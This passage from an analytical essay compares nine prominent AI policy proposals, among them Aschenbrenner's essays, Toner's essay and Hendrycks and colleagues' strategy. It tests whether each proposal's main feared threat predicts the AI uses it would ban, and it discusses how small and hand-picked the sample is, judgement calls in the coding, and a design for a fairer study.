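| Kulveit and colleagues' paper | Competition without a culprit | Many | – | Competition wears down limits | A few uses of AI, mostly as a stopgap | Partly |
| Aschenbrenner's essays | An autocracy with superintelligence | One | Superintelligence defeats nuclear deterrence | A safety treaty is fanciful | Rivals' projects | No |
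| Toner's essay | Misuse | Many | Society can prepare if it starts early | Lasting limits on access will fail | Very little | No |

A document's main threat fully predicts its bans in four cases, partly in three and not at all in two. The other columns explain most of the failures. Toner fears the same attacks as Hendrycks and colleagues but expects access controls to fail. Kulveit and colleagues propose few bans for a similar reason. Plan A permits AI that someone worried only about misalignment would forbid, mainly because its authors doubt that a stricter deal would last. Aschenbrenner fears that one country will dominate, but he would ban only other countries' projects because he expects somebody to win and doesn't trust a treaty to stop everyone.

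The proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to explain by the threats they fear. Their fears of terrorists and of dominance by rivals lead to the expected bans, but their fear of uncontrolled AI leads them to propose deterrence instead of a halt.

A proposal's bans are also a poor guide to its threat model. Plan A, the Act and Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy all oppose AI that rapidly improves AI without people in control. The Act's sponsors mainly fear losing control of such AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues see it as the clearest sign that a rival is seeking dominance.

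This evidence doesn't support a precise figure. Even in a random sample, four successes out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. These nine documents are a hand-picked sample of prominent plans, nearly all by people in the United States or Britain. They were chosen partly because they differ, which probably exaggerates how varied the bans are. They are also not independent, because their authors read and answer one another.

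The coding involves judgement too. The Act's weapons trait is a reason to mark the Act "partly", and someone who considered misalignment the main fear behind Plan A could mark Plan A "no". The success rate would then fall from four to three out of nine. Knowing the ban in advance also makes it easier to find that a fear predicts it. And if, as Toner suspects, some authors name the danger that sounds most respectable, a stated fear may match a ban only because they chose it to justify the ban.

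A fairer test would use two groups of readers and a much larger collection of plans, including Chinese ones. One group would predict each plan's bans from its author's fears alone, while the other would record the actual bans without knowing those fears. Giving the first group the author's views on feasibility for half of the predictions would show how much those views improve accuracy.
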